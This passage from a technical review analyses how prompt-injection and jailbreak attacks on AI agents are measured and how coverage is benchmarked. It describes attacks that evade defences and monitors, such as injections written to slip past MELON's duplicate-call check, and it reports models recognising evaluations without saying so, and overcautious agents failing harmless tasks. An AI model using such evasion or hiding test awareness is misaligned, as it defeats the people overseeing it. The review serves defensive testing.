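This is better evidence that tools themselves matter, but the comparison is still uneven. A model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so its rate is zero by definition. The fairer baseline is how often it gave bad advice. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues describe both models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral broke the policy in up to 18% of its text answers, depending on the type of request.

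Yu and colleagues also compared runs where a program blocked forbidden transfers with runs where it let them through. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of runs without it. Blocking can't explain the lower figure, because nothing was blocked in those runs, so the gap doesn't support their suggestion that blocking hides about half of a model's bad intentions. Attempts are still worth logging, because otherwise a run with a blocked transfer would look the same as one where the model followed the rule.

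Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model's handling of harmful requests in conversation as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. When tested as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, and it helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. The chat and agent tests used different requests, so they don't isolate the effect of tools, but someone who had read only the chat results would not have expected the drop in refusals.

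### Training one entry point can weaken another

In all the studies above, the user asks for something forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attack comes from text that someone else wrote. Here too, a model that resists attacks at one entry point may not resist them at another.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that, according to the system card, training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat.

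The problem seems to have persisted in the released model. In the system card's summary, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injections in web pages and tools but less resistant to those in text that staff paste in. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences in behaviour from Opus 5.

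Pasted text is a hard case because it arrives in the user's message, u, which the model is supposed to obey. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow the pasted text, as when an employee pastes in a manager's checklist. At other times, the text is a stranger's email with a hidden instruction at the end. The side effect may occur because the model learned to distrust instructions in tool results, when it needed to learn to distrust instructions from strangers. These are usually the same instructions in an agent's training, but a stranger's instructions can also reach the model when a user copies them into the chat.

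So the same email could be harmless to the shop when the assistant opens it with the mailbox tool, but dangerous when an employee pastes it into the message box. A team that saw the model's improved results on tool injections might upgrade without retesting pasted emails, which have been possible since the chat-only version.

### Are these different problems or the same one?

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that acting safely is fundamentally different from refusing to write harmful text. Defamation is harmful as text, so a chat model can be trained not to write it. But the command an agent uses to delete an account is harmless as text, and whether it does harm depends on who asked for it and what they had authority to allow.

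They define a safe action by three conditions:

- **Competence:** it does what the user wanted.
- **Restraint:** it uses no more authority than the user granted. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority granted, then auth(a) must fall within A.
- **Resistance:** it doesn't follow an attacker's instructions.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to refund one order. The assistant could use a tool limited to that order, or one that can change the customer's whole account. Both complete the refund, so a test that records only whether the model refused or complied gives them the same score, even though using the broader tool fails on restraint. Refusing the refund would fail on competence.

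Li and Zhao support their case with three earlier studies. In one, researchers trained a model to reject prompt injections, then tested it with attacks that presented account deletions as software testing. The untrained model refused, but the trained one carried out 78% of these attacks because they lacked the wording it had learned to associate with danger. The trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. In a study without attackers or special training, models used only the authority they needed from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. They tended to choose tools with broad powers because those tools required fewer details.

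Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe and that only a check outside the model, based on what the user has authorised, can.

The opposing view is that the entry points share one flaw, the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data, which Pant and colleagues and Ye and colleagues studied. If so, an attack through a help article and an attack through an email exploit the same weakness, and a model that resists one better should usually resist the other better too.

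An and colleagues' results fit this expectation for a different kind of failure. Their models ranked in roughly the same order of safety with documents as without them, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). They conclude that the safest model in chat will probably also be the safest with documents.

#### Where each view goes too far

Li and Zhao's argument assumes that the model is never told what the user has authorised. Often it isn't, but the shop can write in the system prompt that refunds are only for returned orders. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety prompt did something similar, and all six models made fewer forbidden calls with it. Training also seems to help more than Li and Zhao allow, judging by GPT-6 Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark. Their argument is more convincing when narrowed to facts the model can't check. Even with the refund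 rule in its prompt, a model can't verify from an email alone that the sender owns the order, whereas the payment system can look it up.

They also draw too sharp a line between text and action. An and colleagues' legal example shows that whether an answer is harmful can depend on where the system runs and who uses it, and the same is true of a refund.

The shared-flaw view explains injections better than it explains the other results in this section. When Llama-3-8B answered harmful questions using Wikipedia, and when Qwen made calls that it had refused to help with in chat, the harmful request came from the user and not from a stranger's text. The model didn't need to confuse data with instructions to comply. Those failures look more like safety training that doesn't extend to new kinds of task. The models' safety ranking in chat doesn't carry over to tools either. Across Gupta and colleagues'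 five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is about −0.1. Five models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but the result gives no support for choosing an agent's model by its chat score.

#### Looking inside the models

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Gupta and colleagues partly tested this. For each model, they averaged the internal activity on harmful chat requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the difference to measure the strength of the model's tendency to refuse.

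This refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, picking the run with the weaker signal would identify the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time. In three models, the signal computed from tool prompts pointed in much the same direction as the one from chat, which suggests that both settings share a process and that tools weaken it. In the other two models, Llama and Command R, the directions were much less similar.

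Gupta and colleagues then reset the signal in the tool runs to its level in chat. This eliminated only 13% of unsafe calls for Llama and 24% for Qwen, whereas most should have disappeared if the weaker signal fully explained them. It eliminated 90% for Gemma, but almost entirely because Gemma stopped calling tools. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts more than which action it chooses, so both accounts may be partly true. The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

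### What this means for testing

If Li and Zhao are right, an agent needs its own tests, scored on what it does. The shop would record every tool call and report competence, restraint and resistance separately, so a model can't improve its score by refusing everything. It would include ordinary requests, because an agent can use too much authority even when nobody is attacking it, and would put much of its effort into the refund rules in the payment system, where a pass or fail doesn't depend on the model's wording.

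If the shared-flaw view is right, the shop can save some work. It could use inexpensive chat tests to reject the worst models early, as An and colleagues' rankings suggest. It could also try the same set of injections in a help article, an email and pasted text, and expect a fix to the model to help in all three. Opus 5.5 is a reason to run all three tests anyway, and so is Wang and colleagues' finding that attacks written for tool results hardly ever worked in tool descriptions. The shop may have to rewrite an attack for each place before it can learn much from the attack's failure.

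The two views differ on how well a result at one entry point predicts the result at another, and the shop can measure that for its own assistant. It could take 100 requests that the assistant should refuse and send them, word for word, to four set-ups: the plain model, the model with harmless help articles, the model with tools, and the model with both. The system prompt should stay the same, apart from what the documents and tools require. The tools should be copies that can't move real money. The tester should score the replies and the tool calls separately, and note any call that a program blocked.

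The shop should include the requests that the assistant failed to refuse in chat, so that it can tell whether a refusal in chat predicts a refusal with documents or tools. It should also send 100 legitimate requests through the same four set-ups. Otherwise, an assistant that can't use its documents, like Gemma-7B, or that rarely uses its tools, like Command R, could appear safest.

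## Why do published attack success rates differ so widely, and how should success be scored?

In the Gray Swan competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of injection attempts succeeded, depending on the model. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports rates of 32% to 81%. Both studies hid instructions in material that an agent reads while doing an honest user's task, and both tested models from leading companies.

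*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. Otherwise the comparison is like comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

### How AgentRedBench works

AgentRedBench simulates 24 workplace services, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each of its 215 scenarios has an honest user request, a type of attack and a description of what counts as success. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, plays both attacker and judge:

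1. The attacker model reads the user's request, the service's tool descriptions and the type of attack, and writes the text to plant.
2. Software puts the text into a simulated record, such as an email or a customer note.
3. The target model works on the request, calling tools and reading the results.
4. The judge reads the log and returns a verdict of success, partial success or failure.
5. If the attack falls short, the attacker model reads the judge's comments and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

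The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request. For example, an employee might ask the shop's assistant to email an order summary to the customer's account manager, without giving an address. The assistant could then use the attacker's address because a planted note gives it as the new one for summaries. In other scenarios, the attacker supplies wording for an email to the right person, or a link that the agent repeats in its reply.

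Dingeto and Leeney also tested attacks on requests with explicit limits, such as an instruction to update only a ticket's description. These attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model, so a few words from the user can affect the success rate more than the choice of model does.

### Where the gap comes from

| | Gray Swan competition | AgentRedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Attempts | Scenarios, with up to five attempts at each |
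| Scenarios | 37, with actions the user clearly wouldn't want | 215, with loosely worded requests |
| Attacker | 464 people who saw the conversation and knew the exact action needed | Haiku 4.5, which knew the request and the tools |
| Models | 13 from 2025 | Eight, mostly newer |
| Success | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, a reply that hid it | Full or partial success, according to Haiku 4.5 |

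When success is counted by scenario, the competition's rates range from 35% to 100%, no lower than AgentRedBench's. But participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or more than 300 per scenario, while AgentRedBench allowed five. Counting only first attempts in AgentRedBench doesn't close the gap either. It would lower the benchmark's rates by about a third on average, because 64.8% of its successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

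The choice of models can't explain the rest of the difference, because Haiku 4.5 was a target in both studies. Attacks on it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in the competition and in 79.5% of scenarios in AgentRedBench. The competition's concealment rule accounts for some of this gap. Figures from Dziemian and colleagues imply that Haiku carried out the harmful action in about 3% of attempts, and that its reply then passed the concealment check 42% of the time. The competition's participants also knew more than the attackers in AgentRedBench and were competing for prizes, which should have raised their success rate.

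Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the scenarios. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and chose their final 215 from the 648 that led to at least a partial success against Haiku during development. They therefore call their rates an upper bound and put more weight on the ranking of the models. But the selection may distort the ranking too, because scenarios chosen because they worked on Haiku will tend to make it look worse than the other models.

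AgentRedBench also scores attacks generously. In a later test on three of the models, counting only full successes would have lowered the attack success rate from 87.9% to 83.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 85.7% to 61.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. In about four in ten scenarios, the agent only had to repeat the attacker's link in its reply for the attack to count as a success, which does no harm unless the user clicks the link.

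Dingeto and Leeney give conflicting accounts of the denominator for their attack success rates. In one passage they exclude scenarios where the attacker model failed to produce an attack, and in another they count those scenarios as failed attacks. The 32.1% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches 69 successes in all 215 scenarios, including the 14 that had no attack. Excluding those 14 would raise the rate to 34.3%.

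### What should count as a success?

| System | What to record | When the attack has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The full reply | The reply breaks a written rule, according to a judge |
| Retrieval | The planted passage's rank, whether the model received it, and the answer | The model received the passage and gave the attacker's answer or followed the planted instruction |
| Agent | Every tool call, the reply, and the state of accounts and files before and after | The accounts or files changed in the way the attacker wanted |

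Even an accurate judge can't fix a chat test whose scoring rule counts answers to harmless requests as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of 10 requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering most of those requests would have done little or no harm.

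With a retrieval system, separate records for the search and the answer show which of the two poisoning conditions an attack failed to meet.

Testers should score an agent separately on the calls it attempted, the effects that followed, and whether it finished the user's own task. Suppose a tester runs 100 refund attacks. The agent requests a refund to the attacker's account in 30 of them, and a rule in the payment system stops 25 of those requests. The model's attempt rate is 30%, but the completion rate, which shows how often the shop would lose money with the rule in place, is only 5%. If someone relaxes the rule, the completion rate could rise to 30% without any change in the model.

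AgentRedBench has a combined score that requires the attack to fail and the user's own task to succeed, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. The two results are still worth reporting separately, since a low combined score doesn't show whether attacks succeeded or tasks failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, which stops the attack but leaves the task unfinished.

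### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (TPR × α) + (FPR × (1 − α))

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts.

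In their example, two systems are equally safe, with attacks succeeding exactly half the time on each. The judge classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly, yet the measured success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. The gap comes entirely from differences in the judge's errors. On the first system, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, while on the second it counts 76% and 16%.

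False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% would turn a true rate of 1% into a measured rate of 5.9%. A team can estimate both error rates by checking a sample of verdicts by hand, then correct the result:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Evaluators should check a judge's accuracy separately for each model, because a judge may misread one model more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Accuracy can also depend on the type of attack. For example, gibberish suffixes may produce confused replies that a judge wrongly counts as harmful.

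Hofer and colleagues compared a judge model, GPT-5-mini, with AgentDojo's checks of the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The judge missed no successful attacks, but only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successful against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had worked, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Their figures imply that the judge would have reported a success rate of about 20% on GPT-5 when the true rate was about 6%. Its accuracy on GPT-5 was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it labelled most of the failures correctly.

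This judge was used to guide the attacker, so it scored how willing the agent seemed in its first response, not the final outcome. A team that reported these scores as its attack success rate would greatly overstate the danger.

Using two judges helps less than it seems, because two models can make the same mistake. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 of their attempts, and it agreed with Haiku on 92.1% of them about whether the attack had at least partly worked. GPT-5.4 counted 100 such attacks and Haiku 92, so Haiku doesn't seem to have favoured its own attacks, and the choice of judge probably explains little of the gap with the competition. However, all 178 attempts targeted Haiku.

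### How repetition changes the result

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

The same model can therefore have a success rate of 0.5% or 39%, depending on how many tries each request gets. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that directly compared rates based on different numbers of tries. It reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG, but it judged GCG on one reply per request and its own jailbreak on the best of 392. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

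They then sent the 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness setting turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. A new jailbreak's success rate is therefore weak evidence that the technique works unless it beats the rate from plain repetition.

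#### Why the simple formula fails

The 39% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the scenario. Suppose a tester has 200 scenarios and attacks succeed 0.5% of the time on average. If the chance is 0.5% in every scenario, attacks will succeed at least once in about 39% of the scenarios after 100 attempts on each. If attacks always work in one scenario and never in the other 199, that share will stay at 0.5% however many attempts the tester makes.

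Real results fall in between. Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5 with attacks tailored to a single task and attacks meant to work on many. The tailored attacks succeeded in 4.5% of runs and the general ones in 4.7%, but the tailored attacks worked at least once on about 14% of the task pairs and the general ones on 30%. Each pair faced four versions of an attack, run six times each. If all 24 runs had been independent and equally likely to succeed, attacks would have worked at least once on about two-thirds of the pairs.

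Attempts also affect one another. An attacker learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when participants discovered templates that worked widely. A defender can learn too, and may block the attacker's account after the first suspicious email. A tester who wants to know what 100 attempts would achieve should therefore make 100 attempts, and report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

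#### What no successes can prove

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the highest true rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this is roughly 3 ÷ n. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. The same rule applies to false alarms. Dingeto and Leeney's own filter, AgentRedGuard, raised none on 110 harmless tool results, so its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

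The limit holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. Sending the assistant the same email 300 times gives a good estimate of how often that email succeeds, but very little information about how the assistant would handle a different one.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack comes from a list written before the test, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target or defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used programs that worked much like the automated jailbreaks described earlier, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 people.

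The table shows three of the defences against prompt injection, tested on AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

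Filters did little better. Adaptive attacks bypassed three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

Attacks on another defence, MELON, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times. Attacks written without this information succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker model had this information, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

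On a subset of the scenarios, the contest's participants together succeeded every time, while a search program succeeded 69% of the time. Attacks by hundreds of people are a much larger effort than running one program, so this doesn't show that a typical human tester would do better than the program. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers.

Their results are a reason for caution about AgentRedGuard, a filter that cut attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three models. Dingeto and Leeney measured this by replaying the same attacks with the filter on, so the attacker had no chance to rewrite them. The filter looks for surface features, such as official-sounding audit notices, which an attacker could drop.

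#### Jailbreak methods turned on agents

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreak methods, GCG and TAP, to write injections for 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so the GCG attacks used on GPT-5 were built on small open models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, tailored to one task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
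| GCG, for many tasks | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| TAP, tailored to one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, for many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

TAP did better than GCG without access to the model's gradients. The gradients hardly seem to have helped GCG, since choosing tokens at random worked about as well in a separate test. TAP's injections read like ordinary language. Those that worked on GPT-5 usually presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, for example as payment details on a bill, rather than ordering the model to drop that task.

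Success rates depended heavily on the strength of the attacker model. These TAP results used GPT-5 as the attacker. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the many-task version's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. A tester who used only the cheaper attacker would have judged GPT-5 more than ten times safer than it appeared under the stronger one.

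Attacker models can also refuse. Before Hofer and colleagues changed the attacker's instructions, about 47% of GPT-5-mini's searches ended with an empty injection or a refusal. Sometimes it wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Counting these failures as attacks the target resisted makes the target look safer than it is, so testers should log them separately.

On the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues got success rates above 95%, while Hofer and colleagues got 5% against GPT-5. The target models differed, and Hofer and colleagues limited each TAP search to five rounds. Their 5% is the result of one program with a modest search budget, so a stronger attacker might do better.

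### Do generous test conditions exaggerate the risk?

The competition's participants knew far more than a stranger emailing the shop would. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers as much computing power as they needed and, for the filters, a score showing how close each attempt came to succeeding. Critics can fairly object that rates from such tests are a poor guide to how often attackers will hijack real agents.

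The usual reply is that computer security follows the 19th-century assumption that the attacker knows how the system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it holds. They consider a defence insecure if it can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors.

Hofer and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the extra knowledge matters less than it seems. Their many-task attacks, written without knowing the user's exact request, did as well overall as the tailored ones. Against GPT-5, however, these attacks never worked in the travel service, which the attacker hadn't practised on. An attacker may therefore need to know what kind of system the shop runs, but perhaps not what the employee asked.

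*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark bases its attacks on real ones and tests them on office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the result, says the attacks have worked on leading models from every provider.

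The shop should compare defences by testing them against a strong attacker, because a weak attacker may fail against good and bad defences alike. To predict its losses, it would also need to know how many emails from strangers the assistant opens and how many of those contain attacks, which none of these benchmarks measures.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified AISI's evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so searching an agent's replies for remarks about testing would miss most cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a wider trend in pre-release tests, where several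 of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

A model's suspicion matters less for security tests, which measure whether someone else's text can take control of the agent. If a planted email makes the assistant send a refund to a stranger, the weakness is real whatever the model suspected. One exception is a model that takes more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake. The competition's most widely successful template worked by telling models they were in a simulation.

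A failed attack is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the email only because the scenario looked staged. Some of AgentRedBench's simulated records have the word "redteam" in their identifiers, where the target model could read it. Nobody has shown that this changed the results, but such identifiers are easy to avoid.

The shop could check by running the same attacks in two copies of its mailbox, one with realistic names and old emails and one with obvious signs of a test. If the success rates differ, the rate from the realistic copy is the better guide. The payment system's rules don't need this check, since they block a forbidden refund whether or not the model suspects a test.

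## How much of the attack surface do existing tests cover?

A success rate covers only the attacks that somebody ran. If the shop tests its assistant only with jailbreaks and planted emails, it won't learn whether a customer could run up its computing bill with specially designed questions. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in six public benchmarks.

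### Sorting 507 types of attack

The audit, published in May, started with 932 papers on the security of language models. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack on a running model, then merged the many duplicates. The jailbreak method GCG alone appeared under 29 names. They sorted the remaining 2,521 distinct attacks into 507 types, including 77 methods for generating attacks. The 507 also include 106 types that none of the papers mentioned, which the researchers added from other security literature and their own reasoning.

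They then placed each type in a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques. The goals come from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). Iyer and colleagues decided that spoofing and repudiation don't apply to attacks on a running model. The other four became these goals:

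- **Harmful text** (tampering): getting past the model's safety training.
- **Hijacking** (elevation of privilege): making the system act or use its tools for the attacker.
- **Stealing information** (information disclosure).
- **Disrupting service** (denial of service).

The techniques get past different defences. For example, obfuscation would fail against a model that could decode everything, and indirect injection would fail against one that always correctly identified who wrote each part of its input.

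In the grid below, the numbers are attack types, and the names are the benchmarks that test each cell.

| Technique | Harmful text | Hijacking | Stealing information | Disrupting service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 78, HarmBench (partly) | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Persuasion and deception | 108, HarmBench | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 125, HarmBench | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Images, audio and video | 53, HarmBench (partly) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
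| Indirect injection | 0 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 4 |
| Model internals | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of those cells only partly, and excluding them leaves 4. The other three benchmarks in the audit, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all test jailbreaks and add no new cells.

None of the six tests service disruption, although researchers have published strong attacks of this kind. One, OverThink, makes reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another, ThinkTrap, cut a service's throughput to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A judge that reads the replies would find nothing wrong with a correct, harmless answer, so a test has to measure resources as well:

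token amplification = (tokens used under attack) ÷ (tokens used for the same request without the attack)

If the shop's assistant normally uses 2,000 tokens to handle a return and a planted email makes it use 92,000, the amplification is 46. Iyer and colleagues would also record delay, cost, throughput and whether the answer is still correct.

### How much does the 25% mean?

Every cell counts equally, so the one with 125 types of obfuscation has the same weight as the one with a single attack type. The benchmarks cover 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%. Neither figure measures risk. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a cell may have few attack types only because researchers have neglected it. Their argument is a good one in the case of service disruption, since the shop pays for every token.

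It is weaker for attacks on model internals. Iyer and colleagues point out that one such attack succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG. But that attack works by suppressing the tokens that a model uses to refuse, which a customer typing into the shop's chat window can't do. The same row contains membership inference, which needs only ordinary access to a system, so a team would have to check each attack in the row to see whether it applies to its product.

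Some cells may not describe a realistic attack. Five contain no attack types, and Iyer and colleagues say two of these would require an attacker to get past two defences at once. For instance, a planted document that makes a model write harmful text has to pass as a legitimate instruction and also overcome the model's safety training. The researchers keep all 24 cells, but leaving some out would hardly change coverage, which would be 6 of 22 (27%) without those two cells and 5 of 19 (26%) without any of the five.

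One of the five empty cells, stealing information through indirect injection, has no attack types but two benchmarks, because Iyer and colleagues assigned benchmarks to cells in two ways. They matched each of HarmBench's methods to an attack type and used that type's cell. The tests in InjecAgent and AgentDojo don't correspond to particular types, so they placed those by mechanism and goal. The lack of attack types in this cell is better explained by how they sorted the attacks than by a lack of research, although they describe it as a gap in the literature. InjecAgent has 544 test cases of attempted data theft through planted text, and EchoLeak used the same kind of attack against a commercial product.

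The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, fill the same two cells, so a developer can use one to check a result from the other. The paper also reports that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but this is true only of HarmBench, which shares none with the other two.

The counts of attack types are approximate. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-sorted a sample of 200 attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them. The benchmarks' positions are more reliable, because the researchers assigned them by reading each benchmark's documentation.

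### Where does a false help article belong?

Corpus poisoning is hard to place in the grid. In a check of 13 papers, the automated search had missed nine attacks, including PoisonedRAG.

Iyer and colleagues distinguish the first two goals by whether an attack succeeds when the model writes something (harmful text) or when it does something (hijacking). An attack that puts a false 90-day return period in a help article succeeds when the assistant repeats that period, so it belongs under harmful text, in the empty cell for indirect injection. But repeating a return period doesn't violate the assistant's safety training, and the article doesn't need to contain an instruction.

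This case fits the original STRIDE list more easily, because altering stored information is clearly tampering. The grid narrows tampering to getting past safety training, so a grid for retrieval systems would need a separate goal for causing wrong answers. An article with a hidden instruction to issue refunds does fit the existing grid, as hijacking by indirect injection.

### Benchmarks outside the audit

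The result from Iyer and colleagues is an upper bound on the gap in public testing, because the tests they left out can only make the gap smaller. They mistakenly call it a lower bound on the grounds that they looked at only six benchmarks.

Several benchmarks from outside the audit would probably fill empty cells:

- AgentHarm, in which users ask agents to do harmful things, tests hijacking through instructions.
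- The benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, in which users extract documents from retrieval systems, tests stealing information through instructions.
- *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which includes documents that make a system refuse to answer, tests disruption through indirect injection.
- BenchOverflow, a 2026 benchmark that Iyer and colleagues cite, measures how far plain-text prompts can inflate a model's output, so it tests disruption through instructions.

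By this rough count, public benchmarks fill at least 10 of the 24 cells. Most of the newer prompt injection benchmarks, such as AgentRedBench and MCPTox, mainly add cases to the two cells that InjecAgent and AgentDojo already fill. Some tests cover service disruption, but neither of the two service disruption tests mentioned above combines cost, delay and refusals.

Any such count also goes out of date. About a fifth of the attacks mentioned in the papers from the first half of 2026 were new.

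### What a filled cell can hide

Iyer and colleagues counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark used at least five methods from it or had a set of tests dedicated to it, even if the cell contained 125 attack types. A benchmark can therefore count as fully covering a cell while leaving out most of the attack types in it.

Damianakis and Psounis examine these omissions for prompt injection. Their taxonomy PIAtlas, described in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), sorts injections only by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of where it appears or what it is meant to achieve. Each of the six classes changes a different feature of the text:

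| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command and its priority | An order to drop the current task | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | Text that looks like a tool's error message | 5 | 14 |
| How easy the text is to read | A switch to another language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | A claim to speak for the accounts department | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | A story in which the assistant carries out the request | 4 | 13 |
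| The form of the reply | A demand that the reply open with agreement | 3 | 18 |

By their count, the benchmarks that researchers usually use to test defences for agents include only two to four of the six classes.

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis released AutoPI, a program that works through the whole taxonomy. For each scenario, it does the following:

1. It tries a ready-made injection, if there is one.
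2. An attacker model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. (The published taxonomy has 131, and AutoPI adds one for strings of gibberish.)
3. If none works, the attacker model rewrites each of them up to three times, using a judge's notes on why it failed.

This allows up to 529 attempts per scenario, though the program stops at the first success. Across all the scenarios, it then calculates

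technique coverage = (techniques that worked at least once) ÷ (all techniques)

Unlike AutoPI, *SoK: PIAtlas* counts a class as covered if a test tries it, even if the attack fails. A test that tries all 34 techniques on a very robust model can still have coverage close to zero by AutoPI's measure. Readers who see only AutoPI's number can't tell whether the test was narrow or the model was robust.

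### Why leaving out a technique overstates robustness

Let R be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacks of one class. An attacker can choose the class that works best, so the system is at most as robust as its lowest R. A tester who tries only some of the classes finds the lowest R among those, and

lowest R among the tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes

Adding an attack class can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose the shop's assistant withstands false claims of authority in 95% of scenarios, foreign-language text in 90% and fake error messages in 60%. A tester who leaves out the error messages will report a minimum of 90% instead of 60%.

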